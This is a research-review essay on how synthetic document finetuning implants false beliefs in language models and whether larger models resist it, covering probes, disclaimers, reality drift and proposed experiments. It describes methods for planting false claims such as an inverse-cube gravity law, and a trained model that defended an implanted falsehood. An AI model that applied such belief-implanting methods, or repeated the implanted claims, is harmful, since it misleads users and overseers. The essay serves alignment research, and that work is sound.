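From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the 27B model improved greatly at mathematics but hardly at all at recalling facts. Gemma 3 4B scores 20 points higher than Gemma 2 27B on MATH but correctly answers fewer than half as many factual questions. Ranking these models by mathematical skill would therefore place the 4B model above one that knows considerably more. Within Gemma 3, parameter count is a reasonable guide to factual knowledge, because recall rises steadily with size.

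Qwen shows a similar pattern across generations. The Qwen Team describes the Qwen 3 base models as comparable to Qwen 2.5 models roughly twice as large. For example, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-72B 66% to 58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that demands more reasoning. The older, larger model leads 86% to 84% on the original MMLU, which depends more on knowledge.

A model's name and size may not identify it, so studies need to give the exact release. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives MMLU-Pro scores of 58% for the original Qwen3-4B, 63% for the original Qwen3-8B, and 70% for a later release of Qwen3-4B. A researcher who compared the later 4B model with the original 8B model would be comparing a small model with a less capable large one.

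Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active, so their size is ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It scores 81% on MMLU, about the same as the ordinary 14B model, while the 4B model scores 73% and the 32B model 84%, so neither count predicts its score well. The problem grows above 72B, the upper limit of the open-model comparison. The only larger model in Qwen 3 has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, so its position in the trend would depend heavily on which count one used.

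It would be more direct to test what each model knows about a claim's subject before implanting the claim. For the inverse-cube law, the questions could cover orbits, tides and the inverse-square law itself. Plotting belief in the implanted claim against these scores would test the shielding view without relying on parameter counts, and models from different families and generations could appear on the same chart.

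### The same claim put to different models

The plausibility classes are the same for every model, so they don't measure how implausible a claim is given what a particular model has learned. One of Slocum and colleagues' egregious claims is that New Zealand has a third main island, with a capital called Meridian. A 70B model has probably been trained on a lot of text that contradicts this, while the island may just be unfamiliar to a 1B model.

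Whether this is a problem depends on the question. If the question is whether a larger model is harder to mislead about New Zealand, both models should be given the same claim, and any difference in familiarity is part of the answer. But if the question is whether a larger model is better at resisting claims that are equally implausible to each model, using the same claims would make small models look too receptive, because the claims are less implausible to them. This bias favours the shielding view, yet belief didn't fall with size. With claims matched for implausibility, belief might have risen more steeply with size.

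Answering the second question requires the prior plausibility of each claim for each model, which Slocum and colleagues don't report in their size comparison. The natural measure is the probability that a model gives to the false answer before implantation, but guessing can distort it. A small model that fails at the two-option format may give each answer about 50%, which would make the false claim look plausible to that model even if it isn't. Researchers would first need to check that the model gives the true answer a higher probability on easy questions in the same format.

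### Answers left out of the score

Discarding ambiguous answers on Open-Ended Belief can also distort the trend. Suppose a small model gives 80 false and 20 true answers out of 100, while a large model gives 60 false, 10 true and 30 ambiguous ones. The belief rate would be 80% for the small model and 86% for the large one, even though the large model asserts the false claim less often. If larger models hedge more, discarding ambiguous answers would understate their resistance.

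Small models may instead have answers discarded because they invent details. The judge is instructed to mark an answer as ambiguous if it is vague or if it includes invented details that match neither account, such as a made-up oven temperature. Google included examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 3's post-training to reduce false statements, so the share of discarded answers may vary between model families as well as sizes.

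Slocum and colleagues don't report the share of ambiguous answers at each model size. With that share, one could calculate the lowest and highest possible belief rates by counting every ambiguous answer first as disbelief and then as belief. In the example above, the large model's rate would lie between 60% and 90%, so it could be higher or lower than the small model's.

The judge can also make mistakes, and probably makes more of them on small models, whose muddled answers are harder to classify than a large model's fluent ones. Mistakes that were equally common at every size would mostly add noise, but uneven ones could bias the comparison. People could check a sample of answers from each size without knowing which model wrote them.

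The scoring rule for questions about indirect consequences may have affected the GPT-4.1 results in particular. For these questions, the judge's instructions generally count an answer that mentions none of the false details as agreeing with the true account. For numerical estimates, such an answer counts as ambiguous. Under the first rule, a small model that gives a short, generic answer appears to reject the claim, while a larger model that writes in more detail has more chances to reveal that it accepted the claim, so belief would seem to rise with size. Rescoring the same answers under the second rule would show how much of the increase comes from the scoring.

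## How strongly implausibility protects a model, and whether the protection grows with size

At a fixed model size, implausible claims are harder to implant than plausible ones. The fullest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine were egregious, and five came from each of the other three classes. The strength of this protection at a single size must be known before it can be compared across sizes, and it varies a great deal from test to test.

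### Belief by class, with and without pressure

On ordinary open questions, SDF worked well for most claims but was less successful with some of the egregious ones. In practical tasks, too, belief was high for every class of claim except the egregious one. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When a model trained on this claim had to fix an underperforming trading program, it proposed building the supposed habit into the program and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it.

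Egregiously false claims also sometimes affect a model's answers on distantly related topics. Implanting the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

Some kinds of pressure did little to weaken the trained model's belief. Warning it about false training lowered belief only slightly, and in debates it often tried to persuade its opponent. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted a claim, the model often kept its belief and replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding.

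Asking the model to criticize an answer had a larger effect, mainly on the least plausible claims. In one version, the researchers took an answer that agreed with the implanted fact, asked the model to find any falsehoods in it, and then repeated the original question. Belief in egregious claims fell substantially, while belief in more plausible ones fell less. The request worked better when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

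Context Comparison also separates the classes sharply. After SDF, belief in egregious claims was not high on this test, although Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish gave results similar to each other. Of the three tests used to compare open models of different sizes, implausibility therefore protects models most on Context Comparison.

Two further experiments suggest that belief in egregious claims is shallow even when the model repeats them. In the first, the researchers trained a model on a claim and then also asserted it in the prompt. This slightly strengthened belief in subtle and before-cutoff claims but significantly weakened belief in egregious ones. Perhaps an absurd claim gets more scrutiny when it is stated in the prompt.

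The second experiment used situations where giving the false answer would cause real harm. Slocum and colleagues compared the trained models with an untrained model told to pretend the claim was true. The untrained model dropped subtle and before-cutoff claims much more readily than the trained models did. The researchers report no such difference for egregious claims, so training may have produced something closer to pretence in those cases.

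### What the model thought beforehand

The probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answer in two-option questions is a finer guide than the class labels. Slocum and colleagues scaled the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one, averaged the logarithm of the false answer's share, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating this average to the belief rate after training.

The fit had an r² near 0.6 on most tests, so prior probability accounted for about three-fifths of the variation between the 24 claims. The model's explicit ratings, on a scale from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true), predicted much less of the variation.

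The r² probably overstates how strongly implausibility protects a model from training, because many after-cutoff claims already looked likely before training and could score highly even if training changed nothing. A fairer test would use a claim's prior probability to predict how much belief in it changes.

Belief in the six claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted in open models stayed flat or rose with model size. If larger models had given these claims lower probabilities before training, and the curve relating prior probability to belief after training were the same at every size, belief would have fallen. So either the larger models didn't give the claims lower probabilities, or a given prior probability protects a larger model less. The second is possible because the curve describes differences between claims within one 70B model. If larger models learn more from the same documents,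 the whole curve could shift upwards with size, even though implausible claims remained the hardest to implant at every size.

Plausibility can also fail to predict whether implanting succeeds when the method changes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training a model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim placed in a special tag before its document. The researchers then put a new claim in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

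This method did poorly on after-cutoff claims, which contradict nothing in the training data, in every test. The scoring explains much of this, because an answer counted as belief only if the model didn't mention the prompt as its source. The model had no knowledge of its own about recent events, so it tended to cite the prompt. The method also did poorly on egregious claims when a question assumed the true version or a user challenged the answer. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, and the trends were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but these models are too close in size to show an effect of scale.

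### More documents for less plausible claims

Models also need more training to believe implausible claims. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of training documents, belief in subtle and before-cutoff claims, as measured by Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, was already high at 10,000 documents. Belief in egregious claims kept increasing up to 40,000, the largest number they tried.

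When a claim is implausible, repeating a smaller set of documents implants it less effectively than training once on a larger set. The standard recipe goes through 40,000 documents once in 5,000 training steps. With 2,000 documents, the same number of steps goes through each one 20 times. This change did no harm for the more plausible classes, but it reduced belief in the code-comment claim from 80% to 50%.

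The gap in belief between plausible and egregious claims therefore depends on how far training has gone. With very few documents, the model believes neither kind, so the gap is small. The gap widens as the model comes to believe the plausible claims, then narrows as it comes to believe the egregious ones too.

A difference in learning speed between sizes could therefore also change the gap. If a large model learned twice as much from each document as a small one, then after 10,000 documents it would have learned as much as the small model does after 20,000, and its gap could be narrower for that reason alone.

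### Traces of implausibility inside the model

Activations also differ between classes of claim. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, using 200 correct and incorrect classifications of real things, such as whether a named airline is a company. Like the earlier probe by Wang and colleagues, it classified most implanted claims as true and the correct alternatives as false, but it did not do this for the most egregious claims.

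The stricter probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, was much harder to fool, but it missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

When the researchers removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training data, the probe classified more of the before-cutoff claims as false, although it still often classified two of them as true. Training on synthetic documents evidently leaves traces unrelated to whether a claim is true.

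Slocum and colleagues are cautious about equating a detectable difference with disbelief. They broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features. Some features responded to false statements such as conspiracy theories, as one would expect if the model doubted the claims. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something was, so the probe may have separated some claims because they were unusual or resembled thought experiments.

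A different way of reading activations supports this caution. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely in the output, and counts how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appear. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false claim in the prompt produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. In an SDF model, false claims in general had the same effect, but the one it had been trained on did not.

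A model can apparently encode an implanted claim differently from ordinary knowledge without marking it as false. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because the stricter probe can use any linear difference, while the lens count detects only doubt that appears as particular words. Both results come from models of about 8 billion parameters, so they can't show an effect of size.

### The missing comparison

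The remaining question is whether the effect of implausibility changes with model size. Answering this requires the belief rate for each plausibility class at each size. Slocum and colleagues' open-model chart pools the classes. Their GPT-4.1 chart separates them, but the models' sizes are unknown, and they don't report a trend for each class in the text. Wang and colleagues tested only egregious claims across sizes, so their results can't show whether the gap between the classes changed.

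"Protection grows with size" can also mean two things. It could mean that larger models believe egregious claims less than smaller models do, or that the gap between plausible and egregious claims widens. These invented figures show how the two can come apart:

| Model | Belief in plausible claims | Belief in egregious claims | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 50% | 30 | 4 |
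| Large | 95% | 70% | 25 | 8 |

The large model believes the egregious claims more often, so it has less protection in the first sense. In the second sense, the answer depends on how the gap between belief in plausible and egregious claims is measured. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points in the small model to 25 in the large one, but belief in plausible claims can't rise much above 95%, which limits how wide the gap can be. Odds, the number of believing answers for each disbelieving one, have no such ceiling. In the small model, the odds are 4 to 1 for plausible claims and 1 to 1 for egregious ones, a ratio of 4. In the large model, they are 19 to 1 and about 2.3 to 1, a ratio of about 8. By that measure, implausibility has about twice as much effect in the large model.

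The choice of scale would matter in practice because Open-Ended Belief scores in the open models were already close to the maximum. The level of belief in egregious claims is more useful than the gap for predicting whether SDF will still work on larger models. The gap better shows whether greater knowledge makes a model more sensitive to implausibility.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether stronger prior beliefs are harder to change, using three false facts and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It reports that the most extreme beliefs changed most. But three facts are too few to estimate how the effect of implausibility varies with model size, and the larger model has less than three times as many parameters as the smaller one.

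Another study measures surprise much more thoroughly but doesn't measure belief. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts that ranged from true facts to scrambled words, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model was more likely to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion.

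The researchers called this spread priming and measured it with the score

S = average of (P_after / P_before)

where P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the keyword before and after training, and the average covers test sentences on the same theme. For example, if training raised the probability of "vermilion" in a sentence about sand from 0.01% to 1%, that sentence would contribute 100.

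The less probable a keyword was in its text before training, the more it spread afterwards. Priming was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand and slight when it was higher. All 110 texts for a keyword shared the same test sentences, and therefore the same values of P_before, so dividing by small numbers doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Sun and colleagues also reduced the surprise directly. They rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming so that each led up to its keyword gradually. A text about a vermilion banana, for instance, might first mention a bright red-orange. The models still learned the texts, but priming fell by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. Surprise therefore seems to cause at least some of the priming.

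Sun and colleagues found the relationship in both sizes of PaLM 2 they tested, XS and S. This counts against the idea that surprising text has no effect on a model, at least at those two sizes. They do not report whether the relationship was stronger in the larger model. Priming also differs from belief, because a model can call sand vermilion without accepting any claim about hurricanes or joy, and the scrambled texts contain no coherent claim to believe.

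Directly testing whether implausibility protects larger models more would require many more claims than the open-model comparison used. Suppose the change in belief from the smallest model to the largest has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across egregious claims. With two claims, the average change would have a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to detect a moderate trend. The standard error would fall to 5 points with all nine of Slocum and colleagues' egregious claims and to 1.5 points with 100 claims.

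*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* contains about 10,000 falsehoods, sorted into the same four classes, that could supply suitable claims. Implanting 100 of them separately in models of four sizes would take 400 training runs. The tag method would take only four, one per size, because each trained model could then receive any number of new claims in its prompt. This would make it a practical first test, but it would measure how readily a model adopts a claim from its prompt, which may not change with size in the same way as belief after SDF.

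## Whether knowledge shields a model or helps it absorb the claim

A larger model may find a claim less plausible than a smaller one does before training and still believe it more strongly afterwards, if training shifts its belief more. The shielding view is mostly about belief before training, when a model that knows more should give a false claim a lower probability. According to the integration view, which is mostly about how much training shifts that belief, a model that knows more and learns better should take more from each document. Both views can be right about the same model, so whether the larger model ends up believing the claim more strongly depends on which effect is larger.

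### Where a model starts and how far it moves

Log-odds make the two effects easy to compare. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and negative below that. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model gives a false claim a probability of 10% and a large model gives it 1%.

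| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 10% | 1% |
| Log-odds before training | −2.2 | −4.6 |
| Probability if training adds 4 | 86% | 36% |
| Probability if training adds 7 | | 92% |

After the same update of 4, the small model believes the claim but the large model doubts it. Because the large model starts 2.4 lower, it ends up believing the claim more than the small model does only if its update is more than 2.4 larger.

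One reason to expect larger updates is that unexpected text gives a stronger training signal. Suppose the text forces a choice between the true answer and the false one, and the model gives the false one probability p. Training on the false answer then pushes the log-odds up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is nearly the same at the start, 0.90 for the small model and 0.99 for the large one, but the gap later widens. Once the small model's p reaches 0.80, its push has dropped to 0.20, while the large model, whose p is still lower, gets a stronger push.

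Writing z for the log-odds, t for the amount of training and k for the model's learning speed, this gives

dz/dt = k(1 − p) = k/(1 + e^z)

so that z + e^z rises by kt. Taking the small model from 10% to 86% requires a kt of about 10, and the same value takes the large model from 1% to 80%. Surprise alone therefore shrinks the final gap from 50 percentage points to 6. It can't reverse the order, because if two models learn at the same speed, the one that starts lower stays lower. But the large model would draw level if it learned only 25% faster.

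The amount of shielding an experiment finds also depends on how long the models are trained. After 30% of the training, the small model would be at 49% and the large one at 15%. An experiment that stopped there would seem to show strong shielding, even though it would show almost none if it ran to the end.

These sums simplify real training. Most words in a synthetic document aren't the false answer, every update changes parameters the model also uses for other things, and common training algorithms rescale their steps, so a bigger error doesn't always produce a proportionally bigger change. Still, the sums suggest that a modest advantage in learning speed could hide substantial shielding, particularly with 40,000 documents.

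### Do larger models learn faster?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that they do, and cite earlier work on scaling in support. Part of it is Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, who fitted the formula

L = A/(X^α × D^β) + E

Here L is the model's prediction error after finetuning, D is the amount of finetuning data, and X is model size or another factor such as the amount of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted to each task. By this formula, a larger model needs less finetuning data to reach a given error.

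This supports the integration view less than it first appears to, because the exponent β is the same at every size. Doubling the data therefore removes the same proportion of the avoidable error in a small model as in a large one, and the larger model's lower error could come entirely from a better starting point. With an implausible claim, the larger model starts from a worse point because it predicts the true answer more strongly. Zhang and colleagues also found that scaling depended heavily on the task and data, so a formula fitted to ordinary finetuning may not apply to text that contradicts what a model knows. Their finding that enlarging the model helped finetuning more than enlarging its pretraining data fits the integration view better, since it suggests that size helps a model learn in ways that more pretraining data doesn't.

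More recently, *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each fact appeared in a training text, then compared how well models of various sizes and architectures had learned those facts from it. Most of the models did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones, so some evidently need fewer exposures than others to learn a fact. If size accounts for part of this difference, larger models would also need fewer synthetic documents to absorb an implanted fact, although learning a fact from scratch may differ from replacing one already learned.

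The same result complicates the shielding view. The inverse-square law and the usual oven temperature for cakes appear very often in ordinary text, so small models may know them nearly as well as large ones do. Larger models would then have less extra protection against the most egregious claims than against subtle ones, such as the claim about Roman concrete and methane. But a large model may still know more of what follows from the inverse-square law, which would give it more ways to notice a contradiction.

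Existing knowledge could also directly affect how fast a model learns. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examines facts that a model stores but doesn't give as its most likely answer, so they appear in only some of its responses when it answers repeatedly with some randomness. The hypothesis is that finetuning brings out such facts faster than entirely new ones, and that the same signals predict which correct answers will survive finetuning. An implanted falsehood would be at a disadvantage on both counts, since it has little latent support and has to replace an answer that has a lot. The study measures the rates at which facts are gained and lost using survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how soon an event will happen. Taking the same measurements on several sizes of model would show whether a larger one starts further from the false claim,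 moves towards it faster, or both.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger suggest that belief could get harder to install in more capable models, which have stronger priors and more capacity to notice that a claim conflicts with what they know. They worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and leave this question to future work.

### Three claims in two Llama models

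The LessWrong experiment on the 3B and 8B Llama models was small, but it recorded both where each model started and how far it moved. It tested the three egregious claims about cake baking, the dwarf planet and mathematical results that vary from place to place. For each claim, the experimenter trained both models on the same synthetic documents, then used a linear probe to estimate how true the claim looked in each model's activations.

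The table gives the probe's estimates before and after training, with the change converted to log-odds.

| Claim | Documents | 3B model | Change in log-odds | 8B model | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 40,000 | 0.27 → 0.80 | 2.4 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 1.8 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | 80,000 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 1.3 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 3.2 |

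The larger model started lower on all three claims, as expected if it knew more. On cake baking the two updates were nearly equal, so the 8B model kept most of its starting gap and finished close to even odds, while the 3B model finished fairly convinced. This result is what we would expect if knowledge shields a model. On mathematics the 8B model's update was larger by 1.8, more than the starting gap of 1.2, so it finished slightly more convinced than the 3B model.

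The mathematics claim also had twice as many documents as the cake claim. That fits the idea that longer training reduces a knowledgeable model's advantage, but two claims that differ in many other ways can't establish it. The probe's numbers aren't reliable probabilities either. For both models, the probe apparently rated the invented dwarf planet very likely to be real before any training on documents about it, and rounding makes log-odds unreliable for values as high as 0.99.

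The experimenter also measured how the probabilities of related statements changed. Each claim had 20 statements that it should make more likely (for the dwarf planet, one was that schools had updated their science curricula), 20 negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated controls. Statements that started with a very low probability rose most, and those that started very high fell most. The rank correlation between starting probability and change averaged −0.67 for the statements that should have become more likely and −0.39 for their negations.

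This is compatible with the finding that implausible claims are the hardest to implant, because one result measures how much belief changed and the other measures belief after training. A claim that rises from 5% to 40% moves further than one that rises from 60% to 80%, but the model still doubts the first and believes the second. Part of the pattern also comes from the scale, since a statement that starts at 95% has almost no room to rise. Random error could produce a similar pattern, because extreme estimates tend to fall closer to the middle when measured again, although the control statements showed no systematic trend.

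### Connecting the claim to everything else

The integration view also implies that a larger model should make more use of a claim once it has accepted it. Older, fairly direct evidence for this comes from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which studied out-of-context reasoning, where a model has to use something it learned in training that isn't in its prompt. Performance improved with size in both GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models. A model needs the same skill whenever a question depends on an implanted fact without mentioning it, as when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. However, those models are several generations old, and drawing inferences from new information isn't quite the same as drawing them from a claim that contradicts what the model already learned.

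In the LessWrong experiment, the smaller model showed the wider spillover. In the 3B model, the statements that should have become more likely did so for all three claims, by averages of 0.27, 0.05 and 0.10. In the 8B model, they rose only for the mathematics claim, by 0.16, and fell slightly for the other two. This difference does not clearly count against the integration view, because the 3B model also shifted its estimates for unrelated statements, such as one about whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins, while the 8B model left them largely unchanged.

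A model that has properly absorbed a claim should update only the statements that follow from it. The 8B model was better at leaving unrelated statements unchanged but often failed to update the related ones. The 3B model updated more of the related statements, though some of those changes may have come from the same indiscriminate drift that affected the unrelated ones. With 20 statements in each set and two models fairly close in size, these results are not a firm basis for predicting what a 70B model would do.

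Models also apply a claim more widely when the training documents are varied. When Slocum and colleagues trained models only on paraphrases of the universe context, the models answered direct questions about the claim almost as well, but were much worse at using it in tasks and estimates that never mentioned it. The researchers' explanation is that varied documents force the model to fit the claim into many parts of its existing knowledge.

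The comparison of open models used only the three direct tests, and a model can score high on two of them, Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, after training on paraphrases alone. If larger models are better at working out what a claim implies, the difference between large and small models should be greatest on the indirect tests, which the researchers ran only on the GPT-4.1 series. An experiment could also vary document diversity and model size together. If a large model can work out the implications itself, its scores should drop less than a small model's when both are trained only on paraphrases.

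Training on a claim sometimes has little effect beyond questions directly about it. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions but had no effect on practical tasks or loosely related questions. By contrast, training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect a practical task. Slocum and colleagues had more success with practical tasks, perhaps because a false oven temperature, unlike a general view of factory farming, leads to a definite wrong answer.

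Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran into the same difficulty. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, they report that their models often recalled implanted information when asked about it directly, yet reasoned and acted in later tests as if they had never been trained on it. Writing documents closer to the test situation helped. In their hypothetical example, a test asks a model to revise TypeScript code. A document about regulators' general preference for defensive programming might have no effect, so they suggest writing about regulators' rules for TypeScript instead.

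Højmark and Scheurer think it plausible that this is mostly a problem with smaller models, because larger ones tend to form more general representations of a concept. That would favour the integration view, but they offer it as a guess. They also found that three passes through a smaller set of documents often worked better than one pass through a larger set, for the same total amount of text. This seems to conflict with the benefits of diversity that Slocum and colleagues found. Højmark and Scheurer's documents were about four times as long and their tests were different, so how much variety a model needs may depend on how it is meant to use the claim.

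### Training may blunt the sense of what is real

A third possibility is that training on thousands of documents about things that don't exist makes a model worse at telling true from false in general. It would then accept the implanted claim along with many other false ones, and its knowledge of the subject would hardly matter.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found damage of this kind, which they call reality drift. They asked models whether things were real or fictional and measured the probability of the answer "real". The list included real examples such as Princess Diana and penicillin, well-known fictions such as the Millennium Falcon, and names the researchers had made up, such as the drug tavoxidine. None appeared in the training documents, which described invented habits of AI models, such as a strong concern for animal welfare.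 After SDF, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* 53%, up from 3%.

The same study provides good evidence that drift doesn't cause a model to believe an implanted fact. Nutter and colleagues implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B using both ordinary SDF and a variant they call grafting. Ordinary SDF trains a finished assistant. Grafting trains the LoRA adapter on the model as it was before it became an assistant, then adds the adapter to the finished assistant. The table's second column is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points.

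| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the implanted facts (%) | Gap between real and made-up things |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 87.3 |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped early | 84.2 | 60.3 |
| Ordinary SDF, full training | 92.8 | 67.4 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 |

Grafting produced nearly as much belief as the shortened SDF run, but only about a quarter of the drift. Within ordinary SDF, belief rose between the early stop and the end of training, while the gap recovered slightly. If drift were the main cause of belief, the two should have moved together in both comparisons.

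The LessWrong experiment supports the same conclusion. It included simple statements unrelated to the implanted claims, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8B model, the probe's average estimate for false statements was 0.02 before training and at most 0.04 afterwards, while its estimate for the cake claim rose by 0.38. In the 3B model, the average for false statements rose from 0.08 to at most 0.18, a much smaller rise than the 0.53 for the cake claim. The 8B model's average for true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. But training that model on mathematics problems had a similar effect, so the cause may be training on a narrow range of unusual text rather than on falsehoods.

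Drift could still distort a comparison across sizes if it affected some sizes more than others. In their work on invented habits, Nutter and colleagues found that ordinary SDF narrowed the gap between real and made-up things by 56 points in Qwen3-14B and 55 points in Llama 3.3 70B. For well-known fiction, the gap narrowed by 46 points in the Qwen model and 36 in the Llama. The larger model was no better protected against drift on invented names but somewhat better protected on famous stories, which it may know better. The two models come from different developers, so size is only one possible reason for the difference. Drift also appeared in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion total parameters.

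This probably affected the size comparison by Slocum and colleagues less than the raw figures suggest. When Nutter and colleagues added a document tag like the one in the standard recipe, the average probability Qwen3-14B gave to made-up things being real fell from 59% to 28%. Training one model on documents about many claims, as in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also preserved most of the distinction between real and invented things, whereas ordinary SDF on a single claim did not. The simplest precaution is to ask models of every size about unrelated falsehoods as well as the implanted one, and to check how much of any rise in belief is common to both.

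### Changing what a model knows without changing its size

Comparing large and small models can't fully separate the two views, because a larger model both knows more and learns differently. A cleaner experiment would hold size constant and vary knowledge.

A developer could vary what a model knows without changing its size by filtering the pretraining data. Slocum and colleagues mention *Deep ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which filters the pretraining data of open models to keep out dangerous knowledge and also explores SDF as a way of corrupting such knowledge. Implanting a false claim about a subject in two models of the same size, one trained on all the data and the other on data without that subject, would be close to an ideal test.

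The effect would depend on what the filter removed. A model's knowledge of gravity includes the inverse-square law, which contradicts the inverse-cube claim, and many facts about orbits and tides, which could help the model understand and apply the claim. If contradiction is what protects a model, removing only the law should make the claim easier to implant. Removing the background facts should make the model worse at using the claim, if those facts help with absorption. In practice, the law is hard to separate from the background, since anyone who knows enough about orbits can work it out.

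A version that takes less compute would start from a true fact too obscure for the model to have learned. Researchers would use synthetic documents to teach the fact to one copy of the model but not to a second, then implant the same contradictory claim in both. The difference in belief would measure how much the knowledge protected the first copy, although knowledge from recent finetuning may be easier to overwrite than knowledge from pretraining.

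Factors other than size can also change the outcome. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on the same documents at several stages of one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, from before it learned to follow instructions to the finished assistant. They then added each adapter to the finished assistant. Without an adapter, the assistant's gap between real and made-up things was 72 points. The gap was still 70 with the adapter from the earliest stage, but fell to between 42 and 49 with adapters from later stages. These stages differ mainly in how the model learned to behave, and much less in what it had read. A filtering experiment would therefore need to give both models the same later training.

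The counting method of Christoph and colleagues could be used to test the effect of model size. In a model family with public training data, researchers could choose true facts that appear ten times, a thousand times and a hundred thousand times, then implant a false version of each in every size of model. They could estimate how strongly knowledge protects a given model by measuring how much less it believes the false versions of common facts than those of rare ones. If this difference were greater in larger models, it would mean that they get more protection from the same exposure to a fact, even if they also learn faster and believe more of the claims overall.

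## Whether a model that can recognise a falsehood still learns it

Knowing that a claim is false can protect a model during training only if it changes what the model learns from the documents. If a document says to bake a cake at 450°F, assigning a higher probability to "450" reduces the model's prediction error whether or not the figure is correct. The model could learn to make that prediction by coming to treat 450°F as the right temperature, or by learning that this kind of document gives 450°F while still recommending 350°F when asked.

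A model that recognises the documents as false might learn only the second lesson. If so, larger models would be harder to mislead, because they are generally better at recognising falsehoods. Researchers have tested the first claim by making the falsehood very easy to recognise, usually with an explicit warning in the document.

### Documents with a warning at the top

Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. The short version was one sentence identifying the document as synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. The longer version also summarised the universe context and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both versions lowered belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

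When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised that the content was false. It still learned the claim during training, and the experiment can't show whether it did so without using this ability or despite using it.

More conspicuous warnings worked no better. When a disclaimer described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", belief again fell only for egregious facts. The researchers also put disclaimers in synthetic chats, in case a model is more critical of conversations than of articles. A warning in the user's message lowered belief slightly more than one in the assistant's reply, but neither changed belief in the plausible facts.

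Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate how machine-written a sample of 40 documents looked. On most topics, it rated documents without a disclaimer as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning, yet it still learned from them. Training also changed this judgement, which might have protected the model. Afterwards, it found the documents about its own implanted fact more realistic than before, and it rated those about the Kansas abortion vote and the approval of Relyvrio as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

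A model might also resist if it had information about how researchers implant false facts in this way. To test this, Slocum and colleagues used Anthropic's published description of SDF, with references to their test facts removed. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the description before implanting the false facts, and pasted the description into the prompt for a second set that already had the implants. Neither treatment reduced belief. General information about the method was evidently not enough for these models to identify one of their own beliefs as an implant.

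The best support for the shielding view in these experiments is the effect of disclaimers on egregious facts. Perhaps a warning helps only when the model already treats the claim as very unlikely. Warnings might then work on more claims in larger models, because their broader knowledge makes more claims implausible. Slocum and colleagues did not vary model size in these tests, so the results can't show whether this happens.

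### Negation Neglect

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried much heavier warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated synthetic documents for each claim, then added several sentences at the start and end of every document stating that the content was false. The heaviest version also put a warning before and after each sentence that mentioned the claim.

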